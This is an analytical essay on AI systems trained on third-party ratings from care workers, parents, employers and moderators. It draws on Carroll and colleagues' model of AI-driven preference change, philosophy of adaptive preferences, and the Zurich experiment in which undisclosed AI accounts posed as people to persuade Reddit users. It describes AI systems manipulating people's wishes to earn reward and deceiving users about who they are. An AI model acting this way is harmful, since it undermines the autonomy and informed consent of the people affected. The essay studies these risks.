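An outside judge can also see problems that a satisfied user misses. Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *It's the only thing I can trust*, asked 11 autistic adults to bring their own questions about communication at work to two chatbots. One ran on GPT-4, and the other was secretly a graduate student who had consulted a job coach beforehand. Nine of the 11 preferred the real chatbot, and they rated its helpfulness 5.75 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.2 for the student's.

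Users liked the chatbot's clear structure, its speed and the chance to ask questions without anyone judging them. Several had been hurt or ignored when they turned to family or employers for help. Many of the qualities they praised concerned how the chatbot communicated and had little to do with whether its advice was sound.

The job coach, who specialised in preparing neurodivergent people for work, then read the conversations. She thought much of the advice resembled her own and called one passage "perfect", but she worried that some of it could mislead. The chatbot told people to "be approachable" without explaining what that involves, and tended to assume that a difficult talk with a supervisor would go well. It also told a veterinary assistant to make the client's satisfaction a top priority during a confrontation, which the coach feared could push the assistant to overexert herself.

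The coach often objected that the chatbot's advice suited non-autistic people too well. Training on her ratings might have made the chatbot more useful to its users in ways that training on their own ratings would not. However, Jang and colleagues warn that practitioners generally encourage some conformity to workplace norms, which many autistic people resent, so training on coaches' ratings could also teach a chatbot to recommend masking.

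The study can't settle who was right. It relied on one coach's judgment of transcripts and didn't follow the participants back to work to see whether the advice helped. Missing information may explain part of the disagreement, because only two participants told the chatbot they were autistic. The advice improved somewhat when they did, but still had some of the same faults. Other autistic users have felt they had to disclose their autism to get relevant advice, according to *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026).

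### Robots that act as mentors

Similar disagreements can arise over robots for autistic people. A developer could reward such a robot for the user's reactions or for scores from a therapist or teacher, and the two kinds of reward may favour different designs. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) cites several studies in which autistic people preferred robots and chatbots that were not human-like, whereas human-like features may make other users more satisfied. A therapist who likes a human-like face might therefore score a robot highly even though the autistic child using it would rather not have it.

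The same paper cites a systematic review which found that researchers often give robots the role of mentors that help autistic people become more like everyone else, and warned that this puts the user in the weaker position. If a therapist scored such a robot by how often a child made eye contact, the reward would promote a goal that only about a fifth of the autistic adults in Baiden and colleagues' survey endorsed. Rewarding the robot for the child's enjoyment would also be flawed, because it could earn that reward by entertaining the child without teaching anything.

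### What these studies leave untested

None of these studies trained a model on one person's ratings and then measured the effect on someone else. CareDistance separates the caregiver from the patient but involves no training. Williams and colleagues trained their models on the user's own approval. Jang and colleagues collected ratings from both the affected people and an outside judge but didn't use either set for training.

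Several steps in Ruth's story therefore rest on theory and indirect evidence. Mishra and colleagues' simulated caregivers never scored the advice, so it is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, that a parent would give a higher score to a model that wrote the prescription. The results also don't show how much further a model would give in if a developer trained it on such scores.

The largest gap in these tests is that they don't measure whether the AI changes the affected person. The baby with reflux, the absent sibling and the victim of the theft never talk to the AI, so it can't persuade them of anything, whereas Ruth talks to her assistant all day. To learn whether training on a care worker's scores would make the assistant gradually weaken Ruth's wishes, researchers would need someone in her position whose wishes they had recorded beforehand.

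They would also need more time. CareDistance conversations last at most five turns, and Williams and colleagues got their results from exchanges of one or two turns. When they tried training over as many as ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly over the shorter exchanges. They expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods for long conversations improve, but none of these experiments has yet trained a model to persuade someone over several weeks.

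## Changes the person later accepts

Suppose an assistant talks someone out of a wish over several weeks. She would have objected beforehand, but afterwards she is glad it did. Ruth's case followed this pattern, since persuasion raised her own score for the outcome from −3 to +1. One could say that the assistant helped her see sense, or that it produced the approval that is now used to excuse its behavior.

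Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The developer trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, though she might have been horrified by that outcome when she first asked for help.

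### Sour grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some ripe grapes and declares them sour. Jon Elster used the story to pose a problem for utilitarians in *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter first published in 1983. If a society should simply give people what they want, it does the fox no wrong by keeping the grapes from him, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason for withholding them. Elster called such wishes *adaptive preferences*. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on his account, the adjustment is an unconscious reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach.

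In a broader sense, an adaptive preference is any wish a person forms by adjusting to limited options or to pressure. A resident who stops asking for walks because nobody has come for a month has adapted to limited options. If an assistant has also spent that month talking to her about falls, she has adapted to pressure too.

Nussbaum (2001) argues in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* that some of people's existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. Her list of central human capabilities, which she thinks everyone should have, includes many that women have often not wanted for themselves. To limit paternalism, she asks governments to secure each capability but let people decide whether to use it. In a care home, this would mean Ruth must be able to go outdoors, whether or not she chooses to. Nussbaum concedes that many people don't reason with the critical reflection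 she associates with choice.

For Serene Khader, the problem with adaptive preferences is harm, not irrationality. In her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that don't favour flourishing, and we believe the person might give it up after examining it and experiencing better conditions. Khader avoids saying that the bad conditions caused the preference because she doesn't want to portray people as mere victims.

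Khader also warns of three mistakes that outsiders make. They assume that a person prefers what she chose when she was only making the best of bad options. They overlook trade-offs, such as when a woman risks HIV because angering her husband could endanger her income and physical safety. And they mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. If Ruth stays in because nobody has time to go out with her, a care worker who records that she prefers staying in makes the first mistake.

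Calling a wish adaptive gives other people a reason to discount it, and they can abuse that reason. When disabled people deny that disability makes their lives worse, as many do, outsiders can always answer that those people have merely adapted. In *Disability, rationality, and justice*, Begon (2018) describes pervasive mistrust of underrepresented groups as a serious epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people as sources of knowledge.

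The label can also weaken a person's protection against interference, because autonomy acts as a barrier to unchecked paternalism (*Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020), Khader criticises theories on which people are autonomous only if their social conditions meet some moral standard. She argues that using these theories to limit paternalism leads to perverse conclusions. An oppressed person would count as less autonomous because of the oppression, and so could have less protection against further interference.

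Khader argues that people who want to help should work out the aims together with those they are helping. She also denies that adaptive preferences show a lack of autonomy. Her reviewer thinks this denial rests on a bad inference, because it may be wrong to treat people as lacking autonomy even if they do lack it.

A care worker could use the label to dismiss Ruth's wish to go out as a habit left over from her old life, or to dismiss her later contentment as sour grapes. With nothing else to go on, she will probably apply it to whichever she finds less convenient.

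### Wanting someone to be content

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill answered the argument that men's rule over women was unlike other tyrannies because women accepted it. He replied that many did not, and that thousands had petitioned Parliament for the vote. Others had learned to repress such wishes as improper for their sex, and a wife who complained of ill-treatment risked more of it. Mill added that people under a long-established power always begin by complaining of its abuse, not of the power itself, so the absence of larger demands was little evidence that women accepted men's rule.

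He also thought men had a special reason to shape what women wanted: "Men do not want solely the obedience of women, they want their sentiments." Other masters could rely on fear, but most men wanted a willing companion, so they used education to teach girls that a woman's character was to submit and live for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* still lists excessive deference to other people's wishes among the hard cases for theories of autonomy, next to adaptive preferences.

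A care worker may want something similar, usually out of kindness. Most people who look after someone would rather see her happy with the arrangements than resigned to them, and would give a higher score to an assistant that made her happy. Training on those scores would reward the assistant for making Ruth pleased to stay indoors as well as quiet about it. The training would then have helped produce her approval, so her approval could hardly be independent evidence that the training had gone well.

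### Which version of the person gives the score

Carroll and colleagues put the problem in mathematical form. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. The world is in a state s, the AI takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. A fixed reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each step. In their *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, or DR-MDP, the person who does the scoring can change as well:

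M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, {R_θ}⟩

S is the set of states of the world and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of states of mind the person could be in, where a state of mind includes anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. R_θ is the person's evaluation function in state of mind θ, so the same person can score the same step differently in different states of mind.

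If one policy is best by the scores of every version of the person, the developer can choose it. If no policy is, Carroll and colleagues call the situation *normatively ambiguous*, and the developer has to decide which versions' scores to add up.

Suppose a recommender could turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. At each step, it either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. Before his conversion, Bob scores being shown the theories at −100 and the recommender doing nothing at 10. After it, he scores them at 100 and −100 respectively. One exposure converts him, and he reverts as soon as the recommender stops showing him the theories.

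Suppose the developer adds up the scores Bob gives at each moment over H steps. The totals are

always influence: −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

never influence: 10H

Over two steps, influencing Bob earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, influence earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30, and the lead grows by 90 with each further step. Influence therefore earns more over any horizon longer than two steps. Three steps of influence would total −300 if the unconverted Bob scored them all, and 300 if the converted Bob did.

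One possible objection is that Bob should have scored his conversion far lower if he minded it so much. Carroll and colleagues reply that if the unconverted Bob is allowed to exaggerate his scores to protect himself, so is the converted Bob, and each would endlessly exaggerate more to outweigh the other.

Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result that doesn't depend on Bob's particular numbers. It covers a class of problems with two states of mind and no way back to the original one. If the changed person's long-run average score is higher than any the unchanged person would give, moment-by-moment scoring rewards the change over a long enough horizon.

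In a more appealing example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once it does, she feels energetic and wants it to nudge her in future, even when she is tired. Many people would object to Bob's conversion but be happy about Diana's workout. However, the two cases have identical states, probabilities and scores, so any rule that uses only these must treat Bob and Diana alike.

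### Eight ways to choose

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Besides Bob and Diana, their examples include Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life, and a reader who enjoys clickbait at first and then loses faith in the service that recommends it. They adapt Derek's case from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What it blocks | What it permits |
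|---|---|---|---|
| Current | The person at each step | Making Derek a poet, since he would be unhappy from then on | Converting Bob, given more than two steps |
| Final | The person at the end, judging every step | Changes the person regrets at the end | Any change that ends in approval, including converting Bob in a single step |
| Initial | The person at the start, judging every step | Converting Bob | Locking people into early wishes; making Derek a poet |
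| Uninfluenced | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Converting Bob; locking people into wishes they would have outgrown | Making Derek a poet |
| Constrained | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how their evaluations develop | All influence on evaluations, good or bad | Help that leaves evaluations alone |
| Short-horizon | The person now, for the next step only | Converting Bob, because there is no time to recover the 100 points | Clickbait; keeping Bob converted if he already is |
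| Privileged | One version that somebody has picked as the right one | Whatever that version rejects | Whatever that version approves |
| Agreement of all | Every version the person could become | Anything that leaves one version worse off than without the AI | Only changes that every version accepts |

Scoring by the person's initial evaluations, a seemingly natural protection close to Hibbard's proposal to judge the future by the values people have now, can reward an AI for keeping the person from changing his mind. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his evaluations, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovers. Recording his evaluations again from time to time may not help, because he will repeat the opinions the AI has kept him in. A therapy chatbot could do this to a client who endorses unhealthy ways of thinking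 when he signs up and would later have come to doubt them.

Training an AI on a person's initial evaluations can also reward it for changing them into someone who hates the result. The ambitious Derek scores being a poet highly, so the AI pushes him to become one, and from then on he scores every step at −10.

Requiring agreement is the most cautious of the eight. Every version of the person must expect at least as high a total with the AI as without it. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the developer picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets the requirement, which seems right. Doing nothing is also the only option in Diana's case, so she stays on the couch.

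Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be very useful. They consider ordinary RLHF closest to the final objective, because people judge a reply after it has affected them. It also resembles the short-horizon objective, because it usually scores one reply at a time. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people help one another in acceptable ways without having settled which version of a person counts.

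### When someone else gives the score

All of these objectives use the evaluations of some version of the affected person. If a care worker scores Ruth's assistant, the objective becomes

U = Σ r(sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

where r is the care worker's evaluation function and θₜ is Ruth's state of mind at step t. Ruth's own functions, R_θ, have dropped out. Her state of mind appears only as an input, alongside the state of the room, as one more thing that the assistant can change and the care worker may have opinions about. With the care worker's evaluations held fixed, this is an ordinary Markov decision process again, and the ambiguity has gone. It has gone only because Ruth's evaluations no longer count.

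A developer could still apply the eight objectives to the care worker. Scoring the assistant by her initial evaluations, for instance, would remove its direct reward for changing her standards, but would not help Ruth.

A short horizon also no longer protects Bob if his brother gives the scores. It protected the unconverted Bob because converting him would have immediately lost the AI 100 points. Suppose the brother gives 10 points for each step that leaves Bob sharing the brother's theories and 0 for any other step. Then converting Bob earns the AI points from the first step, even if the developer counts only that step.

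If the care worker's score depends on Ruth's evaluations, for example because the care worker asks herself what Ruth would say, then those evaluations are part of the objective again. But the care worker has to decide whether to go by Ruth's views from before the change or after it, which is the same choice the developer faced with Bob.

### School, addiction and therapy

If a person later approves of a change, that surely counts in its favor. Parents make children learn to read, and few of those children regret it as adults. *Constructive Alignment* cites moral education and the treatment of addiction as areas where institutions openly try to shape what people want.

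The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected in 2022 that a nudge could pass this test by manipulating the person's preferences. He suggested requiring that people judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues, who discuss both proposals, describe their own requirement of agreement as a generalisation of Pettigrew's.

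Learning to read passes Paul and Sunstein's test but often fails Pettigrew's, because many six-year-olds would refuse to learn. A sect that raises children to be grateful for their upbringing could get the same two results, so neither test distinguishes literacy from indoctrination. What the child can do afterwards is a more useful difference, because someone who can read can look up arguments against her own school.

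Asking people beforehand has its own problem. Paul argued in 2014 that people have no rational basis for a decision that will change the self, since the values they would use to make it are among the things that will change. *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2018) similarly argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in time and good from another. If so, a person's earlier objection to a change and later approval of it may both be correct.

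Pettigrew's answer, in a 2019 book, is to take a weighted average of the evaluations of one's different selves. In Bob's case, with equal weights, a step of conspiracy theories averages 0 and a step without them averages −45, so under this theory the AI should convert him. The same is true whenever the converted Bob has more than about 35% of the weight. If conversion made him feel twice as strongly, 22% would be enough. Weighting can therefore reward an AI for making people more fervent. However, Pettigrew designed the theory for people deciding about their own lives, who have less reason to create fervour than an AI trained on approval does.

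Later approval has firmer support when a person enters addiction treatment voluntarily. A man in a clinic may badly want a drink on the third day and be thankful a year later that nobody brought him one. *Constructive Alignment* distinguishes immediate wants from practical goals, long-term commitments and values, all of which a person can have at once. The man had already committed to giving up drinking when the craving came, so the clinic is helping him follow one of his own wishes over another. Ruth never asked anyone to help her stop wanting walks. Someone whom a court sends to treatment against his will hasn't asked for help either, so the argument for treating him depends much more on his later gratitude.

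Therapy can change what a client wants in ways that neither she nor the therapist planned. But she usually chose to come, and she can argue with the therapist or leave. Her approval at the end is informative because she had many chances to withhold it. If a process would have produced her approval whether or not the change was good for her, her approval is not evidence that the change was good. Similarly, the care worker could learn nothing from a quiet day once persuasion had stopped Ruth from asking.

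### Marks of a legitimate change

If the value of later approval depends on how the change came about, one can try to judge the process directly. Nora Ammann takes this approach in the workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. Ammann argues that people's values are malleable, that only some changes to them are legitimate, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

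Ammann illustrates the difference with people who come to love jazz. One suspects he is missing something and goes to concerts for weeks until he hears it. Another joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. A third gradually picks up the taste from a video recommender that its owner runs mainly for profit. They all end up with the same taste, so the taste can't be what makes one change worse than another. Ammann judges a change by how far the person directed it and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. By this standard, the concert-goer's change is legitimate, the cult member's is not, and the viewer's falls somewhere in between.

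*Constructive Alignment* adds that people should endorse a change on reflection, that the change should be based on sound knowledge, and that there should be limits on manipulation. Such proposals suggest four signs that a change is legitimate: the influence is open, the person can assess the reasons for it, she is free to refuse, and she can reverse the change later. A third-party rater could observe some of these much more easily than others.

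**Openness.** A care worker couldn't tell from the corridor whether the assistant had told Ruth that it was trying to change her mind, but she could check if she had full transcripts.

She could check whether the assistant's reasons were true, for instance by looking outside when it mentions ice. She would find it harder to tell whether Ruth had weighed the reasons or had just become frightened. With dementia, Ruth may forget the reason by evening and still be afraid.

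**Freedom to refuse.** The care worker knows whether a walk was really on offer, but she also helps decide whether it is. If Ruth has to wait two hours for somebody to find her coat, she isn't free in practice, and the care worker, who gives the score, has some interest in not noticing. Ruth may also hide her objections from staff she depends on, much as the wives Mill described hid their husbands' cruelty.

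No single score can show whether the assistant caused Ruth to lose her wish to walk. Staff could have the assistant stop mentioning falls for a month, offer Ruth walks and see whether she accepts. If she doesn't, her illness rather than the assistant may have weakened her wish. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's evaluations develop with the AI to how they would have developed without it, and they acknowledge that this is hard to determine in practice. A home could compare residents who have the assistant with similar residents who don't, but that would reveal more about the group than about Ruth.

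These marks are evidence, so a change can lack one and still be fine. For example, nobody can unlearn how to read, and a patient may sensibly agree to an operation that the surgeon can't stop halfway. The marks also become less reliable if they count toward the score. If the care worker gave a point whenever Ruth said she agreed, training would reward the assistant for getting her to say so.

Ruth could also judge the change itself. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score changes from one evaluation function to another, which their model doesn't do explicitly. Ruth might then object to an assistant wearing down her wish to go out, yet accept a change of mind that came from a bad fall or a good argument.

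Ammann warns against preventing legitimate changes, so Ruth's old wishes should get only limited protection. Her knees may get worse, or she may make a friend who plays cards in the afternoons. An assistant that held her to the wishes she had on arrival would keep arranging walks she no longer wanted, and the care worker might well be the first to notice.

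## How far parents, employers and moderators may decide what counts as success

A care worker who notices that a client no longer enjoys her walks knows something a developer should want to learn, but that doesn't give the care worker the right to decide whether the client goes out. Someone else may have that right despite having observed the client very little. A satisfaction score doesn't show whether the developer is relying on the rater's observations or on the rater's right to decide.

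### Three reasons to follow a rating

Coyne gives three possible reasons for a designer to follow a rater's judgement. Raters may *extend* the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. The designers can then overrule any rating they disagree with, since it was only meant to match their own judgement. A rating may instead be *evidence* of some fact, such as whether a reply is harmful, and designers who ignore good evidence are being irrational. Or the rater may have *authority*, so that designers have a reason to follow the rating because of who made it, even if they think it is mistaken.

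Suppose a mother rates her son's tutoring program two out of five because he cried over fractions. Her score is evidence of how the program affected him, and an aunt who was in the room could provide equally good evidence. But if the mother gave that score because the program recommended a novel she doesn't want him to read at nine, she is using her authority as a parent. A developer might defer to her even if it thinks the novel is harmless. The boy's father has the same authority, but he has been abroad all month and has almost no evidence.

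Coyne focuses mainly on annotators, who have a much weaker claim to authority than parents do. Taking the job does not by itself give a single annotator any authority. A group of annotators might have some if the developer picks its members at random from the public and agrees to respect its decisions, treating it like a small legislature. The developer's reason for following a rating also affects whom it should ask and how it should treat disagreement.

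| Reason to follow the rating | Who should rate | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| It extends the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Somebody has misread the designers |
| It is evidence of a fact | People in a position to know | Somebody has the fact wrong |
| It is evidence of what a community thinks | A representative sample | The community is divided |
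| It carries authority | People with standing to decide | The raters need a fair way to settle it |

Coyne argues that authority and extension can't be combined, because a developer who picks raters for agreeing with it and overrules the rest has taken away their independence. Evidence and authority can be combined, as in a jury, and parents usually offer some of both. Coyne mainly recommends splitting ratings into separate dimensions and treating each as suits it.

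The tutoring company could ask the mother whether her son seemed upset and, separately, which books to keep from him. Her answer about his distress could help train a reward model, but her list of books would work better as a setting on his account. Blocking a novel doesn't reward the program for changing the boy, whereas training it on a score for how well he is turning out does.

Coyne also warns that if developers present raters as being in charge while keeping most of the control themselves, responsibility for harm may seem to have passed to the raters. For example, a vendor could advertise that families decide what good care looks like, even though the vendor chose all the questions and asked no residents.

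### Wishes about other people's lives

Utilitarians who want to base policy on people's preferences have a similar difficulty, because people also have preferences about how others should live. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin separated *personal preferences*, about what one gets oneself, from *external preferences*, about what other people get. He imagined a community choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, where some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin thought that counting their preference was double counting, since each swimmer would benefit from somebody else's wish as well as his own. If contempt is counted too, a despised group gets less because of what its neighbours think of it.

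The care worker's estimate of Ruth's welfare is a belief, so a developer can treat it as evidence after allowing for the usual errors in carers' ratings. Her wish for convenience is a reasonable personal preference, but the home could satisfy it by hiring more staff. Her ideals for Ruth are an external preference. Dworkin doubted that a political process could separate personal from external preferences, which are often mixed in one person's reasons, and he saw individual rights as protection against the result. A reward model fitted to the care worker's totals can't separate them either.

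The economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that someone who has them remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of their personality should not count. This would do little for Ruth, because the care worker who wants her to be cautious means well. Harsanyi later favoured excluding all external preferences.

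In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin distinguished filtering what goes into a collective decision from filtering what comes out. To filter the input in Ruth's case, the developer would have to know why the care worker gave a score of four. An output filter could forbid the assistant to discourage a safe outing, regardless of anyone's scores. This rule would be easier to check, but the assistant could still learn to delay arranging walks.

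Goodin also observed that people filter their own wishes when they have to defend them in public. A care home could ask raters for a written reason that Ruth's daughter may read. Raters would find it awkward to write "She's less trouble", but not "Frail residents should be careful".

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to Dworkin in 1979 that counting the athletes' admirers is not double counting, because each person still counts once, and that ignoring the admirers would fail to treat *them* as equals. Excluding external preferences would also exclude wishes that most people would want to keep, such as a man's wish for women to have the vote, a woman's wish for her father to be warm, or a neighbour's wish for a man to stop hitting his son.

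The boy's own interest in not being hit is enough to condemn the hitting, however, and what the neighbour saw is evidence of that interest. Treating concern as evidence also avoids an unfairness in training on relatives' complaints, which would give a resident with five anxious children more attention than one with the same needs who has outlived her family. Still, relatives' wishes can matter in themselves. If a father likes two care homes equally, his daughter's wish to have him nearby is a good reason to choose the closer one.

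### Two readers and one book

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen showed that even a little private choice can conflict with giving people what they unanimously want. His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose his neighbour to it. The neighbour's first choice is for the prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

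Suppose the prude and the neighbour may each decide about his own reading. The prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, so nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it. The neighbour would rather read it than have nobody read it, so the neighbour reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the neighbour reading it, so the prude reading it ranks above the neighbour reading it. The three rankings form a circle, and whichever outcome one picks, another ranks above it.

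Adding up ratings does not produce a circle. The invented scores below match the two men's preferences, and they separate how each man feels about his own reading from how he feels about the other man's.

| Outcome | Prude: own reading | Prude: neighbour's reading | Neighbour: own reading | Neighbour: prude's reading | Total | Own reading only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
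| The prude reads it | −1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| The neighbour reads it | 0 | −3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

An AI trained on the two men's total satisfaction would give the book to the man who doesn't want to read it, while counting only how each man feels about his own reading would give it to the man who does. Adding up satisfaction avoids a circular ranking of the outcomes by ignoring each man's right to decide for himself.

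Letting Ruth rate her assistant alongside the staff would therefore give her only limited protection. When one care worker's scores are added to Ruth's present scores, the walk wins with 5, ahead of distraction with 3 and persuasion with 1. With three care workers who give the same scores, persuasion wins with 9, while the walk and distraction get 7 each.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people can trade their rights away. The prude would gladly promise to read the book if the neighbour promised not to. Sen answered that enforcing such a bargain would mean checking that the prude was really reading, which would be illiberal. In any case, Ruth can't bargain over training she doesn't know about. Robert Nozick, also in 1974, preferred to let people decide what is theirs to decide and to apply collective rankings only to what remains. This has much the same effect as one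 of Goodin's output filters.

Sen later pointed out that someone can have a wish and not want it to count. The neighbour may badly want the prude to read the book and still think it none of his business. A rating form could let raters make that distinction, though it would depend on their restraint.

### Parents

Parents have a stronger claim than most raters to decide for someone else. Every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified the 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child, which recognises parents' role in guiding a child "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". Under Article 12, a child who can form her own views has a right to express them in all matters affecting her. Adults must give those views weight according to her age and maturity, though they don't have to follow them. In 2009 the UN committee that monitors the convention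 discouraged countries from setting a minimum age for this right, and pointed out that very young children can show what they think through play, drawing and body language.

English law sometimes lets an older child decide for herself. In *Gillick* (1985), the House of Lords held that a doctor could give contraceptive advice to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent if she understood enough to decide. The judges reasoned that parental rights exist for the child's benefit and give way as her understanding grows. A fifteen-year-old's objection to a chatbot counsellor deserves much more weight than a four-year-old's objection to the dentist, which may change how the visit goes but needn't change whether she goes.

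Parents can see whether a child sleeps badly or dreads school, but they miss much of what happens on a screen. A tutoring program could earn their approval by teaching fractions well, but also by giving the child the answers so that homework causes no upset, or by steering a teenager away from doubts about her parents' religion.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that a child has a right to an open future, meaning that her parents may not close off certain choices before she is an adult and can make them herself. On this view, her parents can take her to church, but they can't ask her tutor to make sure she never thinks of leaving the religion. Kirk Murphy's parents had the authority to approve his treatment, but their approval was poor evidence of how he was doing.

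OpenAI's parental controls for ChatGPT, introduced in September 2025, mostly let parents set limits. A parent with a linked account can set quiet hours, switch off features such as voice and memory, and keep the teenager's conversations out of training data. Parents can't ordinarily read the conversations, though OpenAI may alert them to signs of serious danger. The teenager can unlink the account, but the parent will find out. Using these controls restricts ChatGPT but doesn't supply a score that rewards it for changing the teenager.

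OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe principles for users aged 13 to 17, added in December 2025. Under these principles, the model should encourage the teenager to involve parents, guardians or other trusted adults when a credible risk arises. The option of turning to another trusted adult matters because a parent is sometimes the source of the danger.

### Employers

An employer's authority rests on an agreement to do certain work for pay, so it is fair to train an AI coach on measures of that work. The workers may benefit too. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom were given an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average, and customers became more polite.

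Some tools also coach a worker's manner. In 2019 Kevin Roose of The New York Times described software from Cogito that monitored call-centre conversations and prompted workers to slow down or show more empathy. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild, in *The Managed Heart* (1983), distinguished *surface acting*, in which a worker pretends to have the expected feeling, from *deep acting*, in which she tries to feel it. An employer can reasonably pay workers to sound polite, but it has a much weaker claim on what they feel, and a manager's rating of a call may not distinguish between the two. An AI coach trained on such ratings could learn that workers sound most patient once they believe a customer's abuse is their own fault.

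Managers also see only what workers are willing to show to someone who can fire them. If an AI coach made workers less inclined to complain, compare their pay or join a union, a manager could easily mistake the result for better morale. Workers did not agree to give up those things when they took the job.

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The legislators cited the systems' limited reliability and the imbalance of power in those settings. The ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it doesn't cover inferring feelings from the content of written messages. According to guidelines that the European Commission issued the same month, the ban stops a call centre from using voice analysis to track its employees' emotions, but not its customers'.

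An employer in the EU therefore couldn't reward an AI coach for how cheerful workers sounded, but could reward it for how few grievances they filed, since counting grievances doesn't involve inferring emotions. The Act separately bans manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The ban might not apply to a coach that gently discouraged complaints.

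### Moderators

A moderator can delete a threat to protect its target without trying to change what the writer thinks. If a platform builds an AI to talk to members whose posts attract reports, and rewards it when reports fall, the AI might persuade a man to stop publishing his neighbour's address. It might also talk him out of an unpopular opinion, or make the forum so tiresome that he leaves. Moderators mostly see posts and reports, so all three outcomes could look like success to them, but their authority to protect other members justifies only the first.

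Some people do want their minds changed. On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, members post an opinion, invite arguments against it and award a "delta" to any comment that shifts their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, a second model guessed the member's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts so that the model writing the comment could tailor its argument. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones.

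A delta is first-person feedback, so the accounts did very well by the affected people's own ratings. When the researchers told the moderators about the experiment, the moderators still objected on the members' behalf, because the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments and nobody had agreed to take part. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher but initially defended the project's value, and the researchers later decided not to publish.

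The members awarding deltas didn't know whom they were really talking to, but the moderators did. The moderators were also enforcing rules that members had joined under, without taking a position on what anyone should believe. They couldn't speak for all members, some of whom may not have minded, but their objection protected each member's chance to make an informed decision. If the moderators had run the accounts themselves to win members over to their own politics, earning the same number of deltas would not have justified it.

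AI can also persuade people openly. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024) that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced participants' belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The participants had agreed to the study and knew they were talking to an AI. A moderator could offer members a similar conversation, as long as members who declined could stay if they followed the rules.

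### What AI companies let deployers decide

Companies that train general-purpose models also limit what the businesses that deploy them can do with them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's own rules rank first, then the instructions of the developer (the business that builds on the model), then those of the user. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this order fundamentally unchanged from the previous version.

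If a care home tells the assistant not to place calls, its instruction outranks Ruth's request. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) defended giving businesses broad latitude by arguing that those that restrict their users too heavily will be less competitive in an open market. That argument applies to people who can switch to another chatbot, but the care home chose Ruth's for her and may like the restrictions.

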